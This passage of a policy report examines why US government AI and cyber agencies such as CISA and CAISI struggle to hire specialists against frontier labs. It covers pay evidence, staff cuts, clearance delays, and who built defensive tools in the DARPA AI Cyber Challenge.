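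The most common reason they gave was that release would help competitors. Another was a shortage of computing power, since a lab that serves customers has less left for its own research. One former lab scientist estimated that $100,000 of computing power might produce research worth $1 million in salaries.

If these predictions are right, labs will become more attractive to specialists who want to study the most capable systems, whatever the labs pay. UK AISI offers some of the same access through its pre-release testing, but university groups usually have nothing similar. The interviews are weak evidence, though, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, some came through the interviewers' own network, and nobody asked them why they had chosen their employers.

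There is even less evidence on whether able colleagues attract specialists. Gofman and Jin offer one indirect test. If the best students follow the best professors, universities that lost AI faculty should have enrolled fewer PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships, but Gofman and Jin found no evidence of this. Students may care more about the university's name than about any one professor, or they may choose before they hear who has left. The result is weak evidence about experienced researchers, who know their colleagues' work much better than first-year students do.

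Speed may attract specialists to frontier labs, since a lab can change its plans in a week, which a government department usually can't do. No study here measures how much specialists would give up for that speed.

A sense of mission can draw specialists toward frontier labs or away from them. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 20 of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs at the time, so at least two of those seven held this view about work their own employers were pursuing. They may have believed they could best reduce the risk from inside, or they may have stayed for the money. A government recruiter who appeals only to public purpose will meet candidates who think they can serve the same purpose at Anthropic.

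### What prestige means and how to measure it

Prestige is the standing a job gives someone among peers and later employers, apart from its pay. Researchers can measure it by the job offers that follow, citations, or the number of applicants per position, though each of these also reflects factors other than prestige.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, come closest to isolating the effect of prestige on later jobs. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Acceptance near the cut-off involves a good deal of luck, so two authors can write similar papers and only one can list the conference on a CV.

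Miserocchi and colleagues compared the careers of accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 who first submitted a paper to a conference between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in referee scores, demographics and job history. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, whose chance of joining a company that sponsored the conference rose by 10 points within three years.

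A prestigious publication made male students more likely to join a top company but no more likely to get a tenure-track university job. It made female students more likely to get a tenure-track job but no more likely to join a top company. The study can't separate the students' preferences from how employers treated them, but such a publication does not push everyone towards industry.

This experiment measures the prestige of a paper. A researcher could measure an employer's prestige similarly by comparing people whom UK AISI or Google DeepMind narrowly accepted with people whom they narrowly rejected, and following both groups for five years. If former UK AISI staff got better offers than the people it narrowly rejected, specialists could treat a period of lower pay there partly as an investment. Agencies that want to claim this advantage would need to keep records of all applicants, including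 those they rejected.

The evidence on citations is mixed. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry gained citations at first, but the gain faded over about ten years. The 2025 paper found that the novelty and impact of their research tended to fall after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined top companies were 10 percentage points less likely to produce any publicly cited work than those who entered tenure-track jobs, but their output of very highly cited AI papers rose. The early gain may come from better hardware or a better-known employer, and citation counts don't show which.

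Scientists can now also win the highest academic honours while working at a frontier lab. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. Chesterman and Loy describe the award as disorienting for universities, which had long seen the prize as a mark of academic distinction.

The available measure of interest in public service is the number of applicants. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, drew 250 applicants for 20 places in its first cohort, then 1,300 and 3,000 applicants in later cohorts. This shows that young people will compete for such jobs. But the number of applicants also depends on advertising, how long the application takes to fill in, and how many other jobs are open to graduates that year,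 so we can't use it to compare NobleReach's appeal with a lab's.

### Secrecy and the freedom to publish

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved to another university, matching them by field, age and year. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They also received about six times as many patents as before, relative to the comparison group.

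Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar pattern using different records. Five years after joining a top company, researchers published 57% fewer papers, and 46% fewer AI papers, than those who had entered tenure-track jobs. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. They treat the number cautiously because some researchers may publish more than usual just before a move to attract offers.

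The fall in publication doesn't prove that companies forbid it. A researcher may stop writing papers because the job rewards working products, or because nobody there cares about a publication list. Either way, future employers can't see work that stays inside a company, so they have to rely on the company's name or a former colleague's recommendation.

Economists use the phrase "taste for science" for the value that researchers place on choosing their own problems and publishing the results. Scott Stern estimated its monetary value in a 2004 study of biologists finishing their postdoctoral training. Many of them held several job offers at once, so Stern could compare offers made to the same person. Comparing offers across different people can hide the tradeoff between pay and freedom, because the ablest scientists get offers with more of both. Among offers to the same person, companies that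 let scientists publish paid about a quarter less on average.

Universities can let researchers publish, and so can METR and UK AISI, which publish much of their work. An agency that does classified work often can't, so the National Security Agency may lose candidates to universities for the same reason a lab does.

Joint appointments once let some academics work at a frontier lab without leaving their university. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab used to offer them to established professors, who could go on teaching. One New York University academic said such arrangements had declined, while other professors saw no change. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI academics' income from second jobs grew after 2017, which suggests the opposite trend, but their data end in 2021 and leave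 out most consulting income. Another New York University researcher told Fortune that his university commitments came first despite many offers from industry.

### What experiments show about pay

None of these records can show what would happen if a public employer raised pay and changed nothing else, because governments rarely do that.

Mexico's government did so in 2011, when it recruited 350 community development agents to work with local authorities in poor areas, some of them with severe drug violence. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the recruitment in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. According to J-PAL, which runs and catalogues field experiments, the programme advertised at 106 recruitment sites and randomly chose 65 of them for one of two monthly wages. The lower wage was 3,750 pesos and the higher was 5,000, a third more. The programme tested applicants' intelligence,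 personality and motivation, then made job offers at random to those who qualified.

The higher wage attracted applicants who were abler and more inclined towards public sector work, so it did not put off people who cared about public service. More people also accepted the jobs. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated the elasticity of labour supply at about 2, so a 10% rise in pay brings in roughly 20% more staff. An employer who pays 10% less still keeps about 80% of its recruits, so pay was far from the only thing that mattered. Distance and poor local conditions strongly reduced acceptance, though higher pay partly offset this.

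In a 2019 study in Uganda, Erika Deserranno worked with a charity that was hiring village health promoters, a job that was new to the places where it recruited, and varied what potential applicants heard about their likely earnings. Higher expected earnings brought in more applicants and filled more vacancies. But people who expected high earnings thought the job did less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping others became less likely to apply. This was a loss for the charity, because the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

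The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Uganda, applicants knew little about the job and used the pay to guess what it was for. When pay is the main thing people know about a job, raising it can change who applies. An experienced evaluator knows what UK AISI does and probably has friends who work there, so a salary of $250,000 would be unlikely to persuade them that the institute had become a commercial business. The risk seems greater for a new, little-known programme, especially if its advertisements lead with pay.

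### Can the results stretch to a several-fold gap?

The wages in the Mexican experiment differed by a third. In the earlier example, a lab's four-year package was worth 4.1 times UK AISI's after marking the lab's shares down by half. Applying the experiment's results to that gap requires a large assumption.

If the elasticity of 2 held at every level of pay, the number of people willing to take a job would grow with the square of the wage. A public institute that raised its pay by a third would attract about 1.8 times as many recruits (1.33²). One that raised its top technical salary from UK AISI's level to METR's would attract nearly four times as many.

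Specialists with a lab offer probably wouldn't respond as the Mexican applicants did. A one-third rise would take UK AISI's package from about 24% of the lab's to about 32%, and someone who rejected the first figure as far too low may well reject the second. Specialists whose alternative is an ordinary software job are closer to the Mexican applicants' situation, because the same rise could take the public job from slightly below their other offer to slightly above it. Even a modest rise might therefore help an agency a great deal with these candidates but do little to win people from Anthropic.

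Stern's result also has limits when the pay gap is this large. His biologists gave up about a quarter of their pay for freedom to publish. A specialist at the top of METR's scale gives up less than that in base salary, about 19% compared with a lab's European office. Once the lab's marked-down shares are included, the sacrifice is about 53% at METR and 76% at UK AISI. Mission, pre-release access and a shorter working week might together be worth more than publishing alone, but a specialist choosing UK AISI for them would have to value them at about three-quarters of the lab's pay.

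Pay may now outweigh every other factor. In 2022, Gofman and Jin wrote that the pay gap made it "virtually impossible" for universities to keep their best AI professors. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.5 million a year more than the top 1% in universities in 2021, five times the gap in 2001. They also found that the average AI academic who moved to industry gained 63% more in earnings than one who moved between universities, compared with 23% for scientists in general. Young and highly cited researchers had the most to gain and were also the most likely to leave. This fits the pay explanation well, although labs presumably also offer these researchers the most computing power.

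Some evidence suggests that pay alone does not determine where specialists work. Even at the highest rate in the census records, fewer than 4% of AI academics left for industry in a given year. Many of those who stayed had no offer, so the figure overstates their loyalty, but some almost certainly had one. UK AISI has also hired more than 100 technical staff on salaries that its competitors could easily beat. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, which brings technologists into government, disputes that pay alone keeps experienced people out. She points to mission and the work environment, and says that roughly 11,000 technologists have expressed interest in government service through her organisation. Expressing interest takes little effort, though, and MeriTalk's report does not say how many of the 11,000 could do defensive AI work.

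Both views can be right about different people, so the number of specialists the public side needs matters. In 2024 only 9 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government, while 288 joined companies. If one in twenty of those 288 would accept a large pay cut for the right public job, the government could hire about 14 more people a year, more than doubling its intake. A small testing institute can recruit from a minority like this. An agency that needs hundreds of specialists quickly can't, and neither can one that needs a rare kind of expert, such as a biologist who can also train models, because the few who exist may all want the higher salary.

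METR is the closest thing to a test of whether higher pay attracts specialists. Its salaries overlap with the labs', yet Elizabeth Barnes still found it hard to hire. Perhaps the people METR wants turn it down because it offers no equity, or perhaps there are too few of them at any salary. A record of the offers candidates declined, and the jobs they took instead, would help distinguish these explanations.

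Higher pay also doesn't help an employer that loses candidates before it can make an offer. Anastasoff judges a public agency by whether it could hire an interested technologist within two months. She says that slow hiring and security checks lead people who wanted government jobs to take other work first.

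## Why do government agencies struggle to hire?

Frontier labs can outbid agencies only for posts that are open, and since early 2025 two of the US agencies that matter most for defensive AI work have often had few. The Trump administration shrank CISA by roughly a third, mostly by paying people to leave, and began refilling it about a year later. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, and by autumn 2026 it was not hiring for any of its teams. Both agencies also pay much less than the labs and put recruits through months of checks, so it is not easy to tell how much of their difficulty in hiring comes from low pay, a lack of posts or slow procedure.

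### How CISA lost its staff

Before the cuts, CISA added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025), even though private companies usually paid more for the same skills. It began 2025 with about 3,300 employees.

Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), offered buyouts twice that spring. Staff who accepted agreed to resign or retire early, typically in return for some months of pay without work. In October, DHS sent layoff notices.

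| Way out of CISA | People |
|---|---|
| First buyout, by 28 March 2025 | about 174 |
| Second buyout, April and May 2025 | about 600 |
| Cut teams, dismissals and ended contract work, by the end of May 2025 | up to about 226 |
| Layoff notices, October 2025 | up to about 176 |
| Left purely for a better offer | no published count |

The spring figures come from unnamed insiders who spoke to Axios for *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). Two people told Cybersecurity Dive that closer to 700 employees took the second buyout. The dismissals included recent recruits still on probation, whom an agency can remove with less procedure than established staff. Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that some of them worked on CISA's red teams, which stage mock attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers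 do.

By March 2026 CISA had 2,389 employees, a net fall of about 910, or 28%, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. The 774 buyouts equal 85% of that fall, and the buyouts and October notices together total 950, slightly more than all of it. The comparison is rough, because CISA also hired a few people and lost others through ordinary turnover, and some notices may have gone to other parts of DHS. Still, better offers are unlikely to be the main cause.

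Politics explains the cuts at CISA better than pay does. In 2020 the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, called that year's presidential election the most secure in American history, and Donald Trump fired him. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president still associates the agency with that claim (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*).

Better offers may still have influenced who left. A buyout gives everyone similar terms, so it appeals most to people who can easily find another job. Jack Cable, who left CISA in January 2025 and now runs a security company, told lawmakers that the agency had lost "its very best". But IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* quotes a former senior official as saying, "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave". Nobody has published a record of where the 774 went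 next, which would show how many joined private companies and at what pay.

The clearest case of specialists choosing to leave came in early 2026, when DHS went 76 days without funding and much of its staff missed full pay. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that six technical experts had resigned in a single day, from teams such as the one that hunts for intruders in networks. People with those skills can usually find work elsewhere. They had presumably known about the pay gap for years, which suggests that the missed pay prompted them to leave.

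Outside offers may explain more of the departures across the government as a whole. More than 17,000 federal IT and telecommunications workers left in 2025, according to MeriTalk. About 8,900 of them took deferred resignation and 435 were laid off. The other 7,700 or so retired, resigned or left in some other way, and some of them presumably took better-paid jobs.

### Rebuilding CISA

In November 2025 Andersen's predecessor, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff in a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive that about 40% of the posts in key mission areas were vacant. He promised to hire more people at market rates through a special DHS pay system and to loosen office attendance rules for some technical experts.

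In March 2026, CISA planned to hire more than 300 people. In June, Andersen put the number at 329 and expected to have 180 tentative offers out by the end of the month (MeriTalk, *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*). Later that month, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers that he wanted about 600 recruits and would need roughly a year (MeriTalk, *Mullin*). On 9 September, about 250 people whom CISA had screened and selected were still waiting for security clearances (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*).

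On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and would hire over 400 more, with the usual hiring limits waived. But MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that figures cited in Congress six days earlier put the agency nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. That would leave it with just over 2,300 employees, fewer than in March. If both figures were current, the new recruits had at most replaced people who left during the year.

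The administration's budget request makes the jobs look less secure. For the 2027 financial year, it asked Congress to fund 2,865 positions at CISA, 867 fewer than in 2026, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and cyber professionals. Adding 600 recruits to the March headcount would bring the agency to 2,989 people, about 124 more than the request would cover. The White House may have abandoned that request when it waived the hiring limits, but a candidate deciding in June would have seen DHS recruiting for an agency that the president's budget proposed to shrink.

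### CAISSI's budget and posts

CAISI was short of money before recruitment became an issue. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. H.R. 9363, a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, would authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act.

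The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

The number of people these sums can hire depends on the cost of each person. An employee at the 2025 federal salary ceiling of $195,200 costs about $250,000 a year if pension, health insurance and other overheads add 30%. The lab package in the earlier four-year example comes to about $1 million a year if the shares are counted at their full grant value.

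| Annual budget | People at $250,000 each | People at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current funding) | 40 | 10 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 80 | 20 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 400 | 100 |

These numbers hold only if the whole budget goes to staff. If a third goes to computing power, travel and outside experts, a $10 million budget pays for 26 people at federal rates or six at lab rates. CAISI has six teams, so matching the labs' pay on its present budget would leave one person per team.

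On its careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, CAISSI marks its teams for agent security, real-world testing of AI systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships as "not hiring at this time". The only opening is for research associates, who can join the real-world testing team through a National Academies programme with two application rounds a year. The centre may recruit privately for other posts, but a specialist who heard in July that the government needed more evaluators could not have applied for a staff post through that page in October.

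The notice could mean that CAISSI has filled all the posts it can afford, in which case it can attract enough people at its present size, though it might not at a larger one. The notice could also reflect a hiring freeze. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that agencies restricted hiring for most positions in 2025, when 22 major agencies lost nearly 378,000 employees and hired about 127,000. CAISSI's parent, NIST, lost more than 700 people that year, only about 80 of them through the buyout programme, according to APS News (2026). Outside offers could therefore have played a larger part at NIST than at CISA, though nobody has published the reasons why the other 620 or so left.

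### Who runs CAISSI

CAISI had two directors in the spring and summer of 2026 and has had no permanent one since. In April the administration hired Collin Burns and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Axios's *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce Department official as saying that Fall's appointment was always temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the post was still empty, and NIST director Arvind Raman was doing both jobs.

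In October the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The three would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The centre can afford about 40 staff, so their departure would be a large loss.

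Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House link was already operating informally (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the link will let politics influence test results, while others expect it to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so specialists who join must accept lower pay without the freedom to publish that Stern's biologists valued. No survey shows how many candidates this puts off.

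### From job notice to first day

An evaluator at a frontier lab who applies for a federal post first faces a citizenship requirement. CAISI employs only US citizens, so it excludes specialists who are not citizens, however good they are.

For most civil service jobs, an agency must publish a notice and check that applicants meet set eligibility requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. CISA shortens this stage for some cybersecurity posts by using a direct-hire power. Agencies then assess the applicants, but in the 2024 financial year they used tests of job skills for only about 20% of federal positions, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. OPM, the government's personnel office, wants 75% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. Where agencies rely on CVs and applicants' self-ratings, a self-taught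 researcher can lose to someone with a longer list of qualifications.

The successful applicant receives a tentative offer, which depends on passing a background check. According to a job notice from CISA, the check can cover credit, other financial problems, criminal offences and illegal drug use, and some posts also require a drug test. Applicants also fill in a long questionnaire and give fingerprints. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that investigators sent back 2.9% of cases in spring 2026 because of missing fingerprints and similar errors. Fixing each rejected case took an average of 12.5 days.

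Jobs that involve classified information also require a security clearance. Investigators look into the applicant's past, and an official then decides whether to grant access based on the findings, a stage called adjudication. The most sensitive jobs usually require a Top Secret clearance, and moderately sensitive ones a Secret clearance.

| Measure | Moderately sensitive posts | Most sensitive posts |
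|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision that lets a recruit start work, spring 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |
| Full vetting, fastest 90% of cases, early 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Official target for full vetting | 40 days | 75 days |
| Clearance, average of all cases, September 2026 | at least 176 days | 243 days |

The last row comes from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. It reported figures that officials gave to a committee on contractors' clearances, and federal employees may wait more or less time. Its numbers are much higher partly because they include the slowest cases. Adjudication took 126 of the 243 days for Top Secret, so more than half the wait came after the investigators had finished. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because GAO found that much of the official data for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took.

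The preliminary decision should solve much of this problem. About 80% of people going through vetting can start work before it ends, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies had supplied data. The preliminary decision did not solve the problem for the 250 CISA recruits. Anyone who received an offer by the end of June and was still in that group on 9 September had waited at least ten weeks, which is longer than Anastasoff's two-month test for a public agency.

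The earlier cuts made the wait worse. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the CISA offices that handle clearances are overworked, and that Andersen wants to hire more people for them. The backlog is growing outside CISA too. The council's two reports give different numbers of pending investigations in spring 2026, 121,000 and 152,000, but both show a rise since the winter.

Financial disclosure usually comes last, often after the recruit has started. Employees whose decisions could affect companies they have a stake in must report their holdings, and the law generally bars them from working on matters that would affect their own wealth. An evaluator who owns Anthropic shares could not test Anthropic's models without selling the shares or getting a waiver. Selling may take a while because Anthropic's staff can sell only at certain times. Candidates who would have to give up unvested shares may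 decide not to apply, so the rule can deter people who never appear in hiring records.

The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting, but gives no number. If 10% of the people waiting accept another job each month, an agency that clears its recruits in one month keeps 90% of them. An agency that takes five months, roughly the 148 days in the table, keeps 59%, and one that takes eight months keeps 43%. The 10% is only an illustration, and the real rate is probably higher for a machine learning specialist with several offers than for an emergency planner who wants a federal career. CISA could calculate its own rate by comparing its 180 tentative offers in June with the number of those people who eventually started.

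### Too little pay or too few posts?

Kratsios told the House science committee in July that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. The pay figures support his claim about earnings, but the two agencies' records give more support to the explanation that the government has not funded enough posts or kept the people who held them.

CISA attracted more than 2,200 people over three and a half years when it had money and a stable mission, then lost about 900 after the government offered buyouts and issued layoffs. It still found around 250 willing recruits within a few months. US Tech Force has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies in under a year, according to the White House.

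But these numbers cover every kind of employee. CISA's hiring priorities include regional advisers and emergency communications staff, few of whom could build an AI tool, so the agency could reach its target of 600 recruits and still have too few machine learning specialists. Its chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, resigned in February 2025, and more than a year later the agency had not replaced her, according to Axios. It is unclear whether CISA looked for a successor.

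It is unclear whether CAISI could fill more posts, because it hasn't offered them. UK AISI is the best comparison. It has about eight times CAISI's budget and has hired as many evaluators as CAISI would need, at pay that American agencies could match under ordinary rules. Hiring may have been easier for UK AISI because London has fewer frontier lab jobs and other highly paid alternatives than San Francisco.

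Public employers have traditionally offered job security to make up for lower pay. The dismissal of probationary staff in 2025 weakened that advantage for the people CISA now wants to hire, since new recruits may have to serve a probationary year. The Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw has warned that people will be hard to win back after officials publicly criticised the agency and pushed staff out, according to IBTimes UK. If he is right, CISA will find recruiting harder than it did before 2025, even at the same pay.

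Which explanation matters more may depend on how much money Congress provides. At $10 million a year, CAISI can pay about 40 people, and it could probably find that many specialists willing to work for federal pay. At Obernolte's $100 million, it could pay 400, about four times the technical staff that UK AISI had reported. Very few new AI PhDs go into government, so a centre of that size would have to hire most of its experts from companies, competing directly with the labs.

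## Who builds the defensive tools now?

Private companies, including frontier labs, Microsoft and a number of small security firms, build most of the AI tools for cyber defence. In biosecurity, nonprofits, universities and young start-ups do much of the work. Government agencies mainly fund, test or use tools, which is unsurprising given how few specialists CISA and the US centre for testing advanced AI have been able to hire. The careers of the people who built particular tools give some evidence about whether lab pay drew them away from independent work, although hardly any of them have said what they were offered.

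### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best record of who outside the labs can build cyber defence tools comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the teams' code, the organisers' records and discussions with every finalist. The systems ran on their own for about 143 hours and searched 53 projects based on real open-source software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that a model could not recall them from its training data. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to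 six for a repair that worked, and lost points for inaccurate submissions.

Each finalist won $2 million in the semifinal (DARPA, 2024). DARPA then awarded the top three $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million in the final.

| Team | Home | Final score | Prizes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities | 392.8 | $6 million | Leader and several members joined Microsoft |
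| Trail of Bits | Security company in New York | 219.4 | $5 million | Keeps its system free and open |
| Theori | Security company in the US and South Korea | 210.7 | $3.5 million | Sells a commercial version |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | University team led from Texas A&M | 153.7 | $2 million | Still finds flaws in open-source software |
| Shellphish | University team, including Arizona State and UC Santa Barbara | 135.9 | $2 million | Members founded a start-up |
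| 42-b3yond-6ug | University team led from Northwestern | 105.0 | $2 million | Found flaws in the Linux kernel |
| Lacrosse | SIFT, a research company | 9.6 | $2 million | Released its code |

The scores are a poor guide to the teams' skill. Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the gap between their scores. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining many points partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in how its system submitted work, although only Team Atlanta earned more for finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Many teams needed better engineering to keep a system running unattended for six days, and engineers can learn those skills in many jobs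 outside AI.

The contest also showed that a small team can be capable. The team from Texas A&M was among the smallest, and AI tools wrote more than 90% of its code. Each team in the final had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits, and none used up either, so money for computing limited no one. The teams did not need a lab's budget, but they did depend on the labs' models. About 94% of what they spent on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

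The seven teams' prizes total $22.5 million, less than a tenth of the $250 million that Meta reportedly agreed to pay one researcher over four years. The contest still paid for a good deal of defensive work, but the prizes were one-time payments, and the teams had to decide what to do next.

### Where the teams and their code went

Part of Team Atlanta went to Microsoft. By May 2026 several members were working on a system codenamed MDASH, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). MDASH uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to search code for flaws, has other agents debate whether each finding is real, and then tries to trigger the flaw to prove it exists. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, is now a Microsoft vice-president, on leave from his professorship at Georgia Tech.

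Kim explained the move in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. After the win, the team considered which company to join. Microsoft offered access to the Windows code and to its subsidiary GitHub, the largest store of software projects. Kim also mentioned data, computing power and engineers, and said that the team no longer worried much about funding. Within six months, the team had taken an idea from research to a working product. Kim did not mention pay, but he was speaking to his employer's magazine, where few people would discuss a salary. His account supports the view that resources attract specialists but leaves open how much pay mattered.

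Some of Kim's colleagues stayed in Atlanta. *OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues, describes a follow-up project from the same Georgia Tech group. Eight of the paper's ten authors list only Georgia Tech as their employer, but two of those eight appear under Microsoft in the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Counting the other two, at least four of the ten have had some Microsoft affiliation.

Wil Gibbs, a doctoral student who co-led the 25-person Shellphish team, now runs Artiphishell, a start-up that raised about $1.5 million, according to Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder*. Its software checks the warnings that companies already get from their security scanners. In one test it reproduced about 50 real flaws from 1,000 warnings. Gibbs could probably have found a well-paid job instead, so his choice suggests that founders' equity competes with lab equity for some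 people.

Theori turned its contest work into a product called Xint Code and put it on sale in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Theori brings Xint Code to market for large-scale AI code security analysis* (2026). Trail of Bits decided not to sell its system, Buttercup. Trent Brunson, the firm's research director, told Cybersecurity Dive that selling it would fundamentally change the company. The firm pays for Buttercup's upkeep out of its winnings, according to OpenSSF's *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026).

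No finalist team is known to have moved to a frontier lab as a group. Individual members may have, but nobody has published a record of where all of them went. The best-documented move was to Microsoft, a large technology company that trains some models of its own but relies partly on other companies' frontier models for MDASH.

All seven teams released their code, but most of it soon fell out of use. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a set of slides from an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) meeting, described the systems as "largely unmaintained". Outsiders could seldom run the software because the teams had built it for the contest's cloud setup, which no longer exists. The OSS-CRS project adapted Team Atlanta's system to run on ordinary machines and used it to find ten new flaws, three of them severe. OpenSSF took on the project in April 2026, as Diecks announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (2026).

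Microsoft's hiring can't explain this neglect, because code from teams that stayed together was neglected too. Of the seven research systems, only Buttercup had a continuing maintenance budget after the contest ended, because its owner set money aside.

### The labs' own security teams

Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown software flaws, developed Big Sleep, which in 2024 found the first such flaw discovered by an AI model, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. In October 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes repairs. The two leaders who announced it were Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Flynn, who had worked in security at large technology companies and was formerly Uber's security chief.

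Anthropic's best-known security group, the Frontier Red Team, tests what the company's models can do and works on defences. At the time of a Bloomberg report cited in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, it had 15 people, a tiny part of the company's staff. Its head, Logan Graham, used to be a special adviser to the British prime minister. Dave Orr, who leads the separate Safeguards team, was a director of engineering at Google DeepMind, according to Willison's weblog.

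The group's work feeds into Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. In a few weeks, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because a small group can do this when it has a very capable model before anyone else, the number of defence specialists a lab employs is a poor measure of how much defensive work it can do.

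OpenAI has renamed its security tools several times. Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws, became Codex Security in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. In June the company expanded its Daybreak programme with a specialised security model and tools that find and repair software flaws (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). By August the range included Daybreak Blue, which gives defenders general models that refuse fewer of their requests, and Daybreak Red, which offers specialised models for authorised attack testing. Another product, Defense Factory, runs scans and repairs together.

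Clint Gibler left Semgrep, a company whose software scans code for flaws, in mid-2026 to lead OpenAI's cyber work. Mike Aiello, a former chief technology officer at the security firm Secureworks and chief information security officer at Goldman Sachs, joined with him. In tl;dr sec's *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, Gibler wrote that he had been happy at Semgrep and was not looking for a job when an OpenAI recruiter contacted him. He called the offer a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and was impressed that his future colleagues felt a duty to secure the world's software.

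Gibler's move from Semgrep, an independent maker of defensive tools, to OpenAI is the clearest case in cyber defence of the pattern described in the argument about lab hiring. He still works on defence, and nothing he wrote suggests that Semgrep's products suffered. He didn't mention pay either. It probably played a part, since an OpenAI offer in 2026 almost certainly included valuable equity, but that is an inference from what the company pays others.

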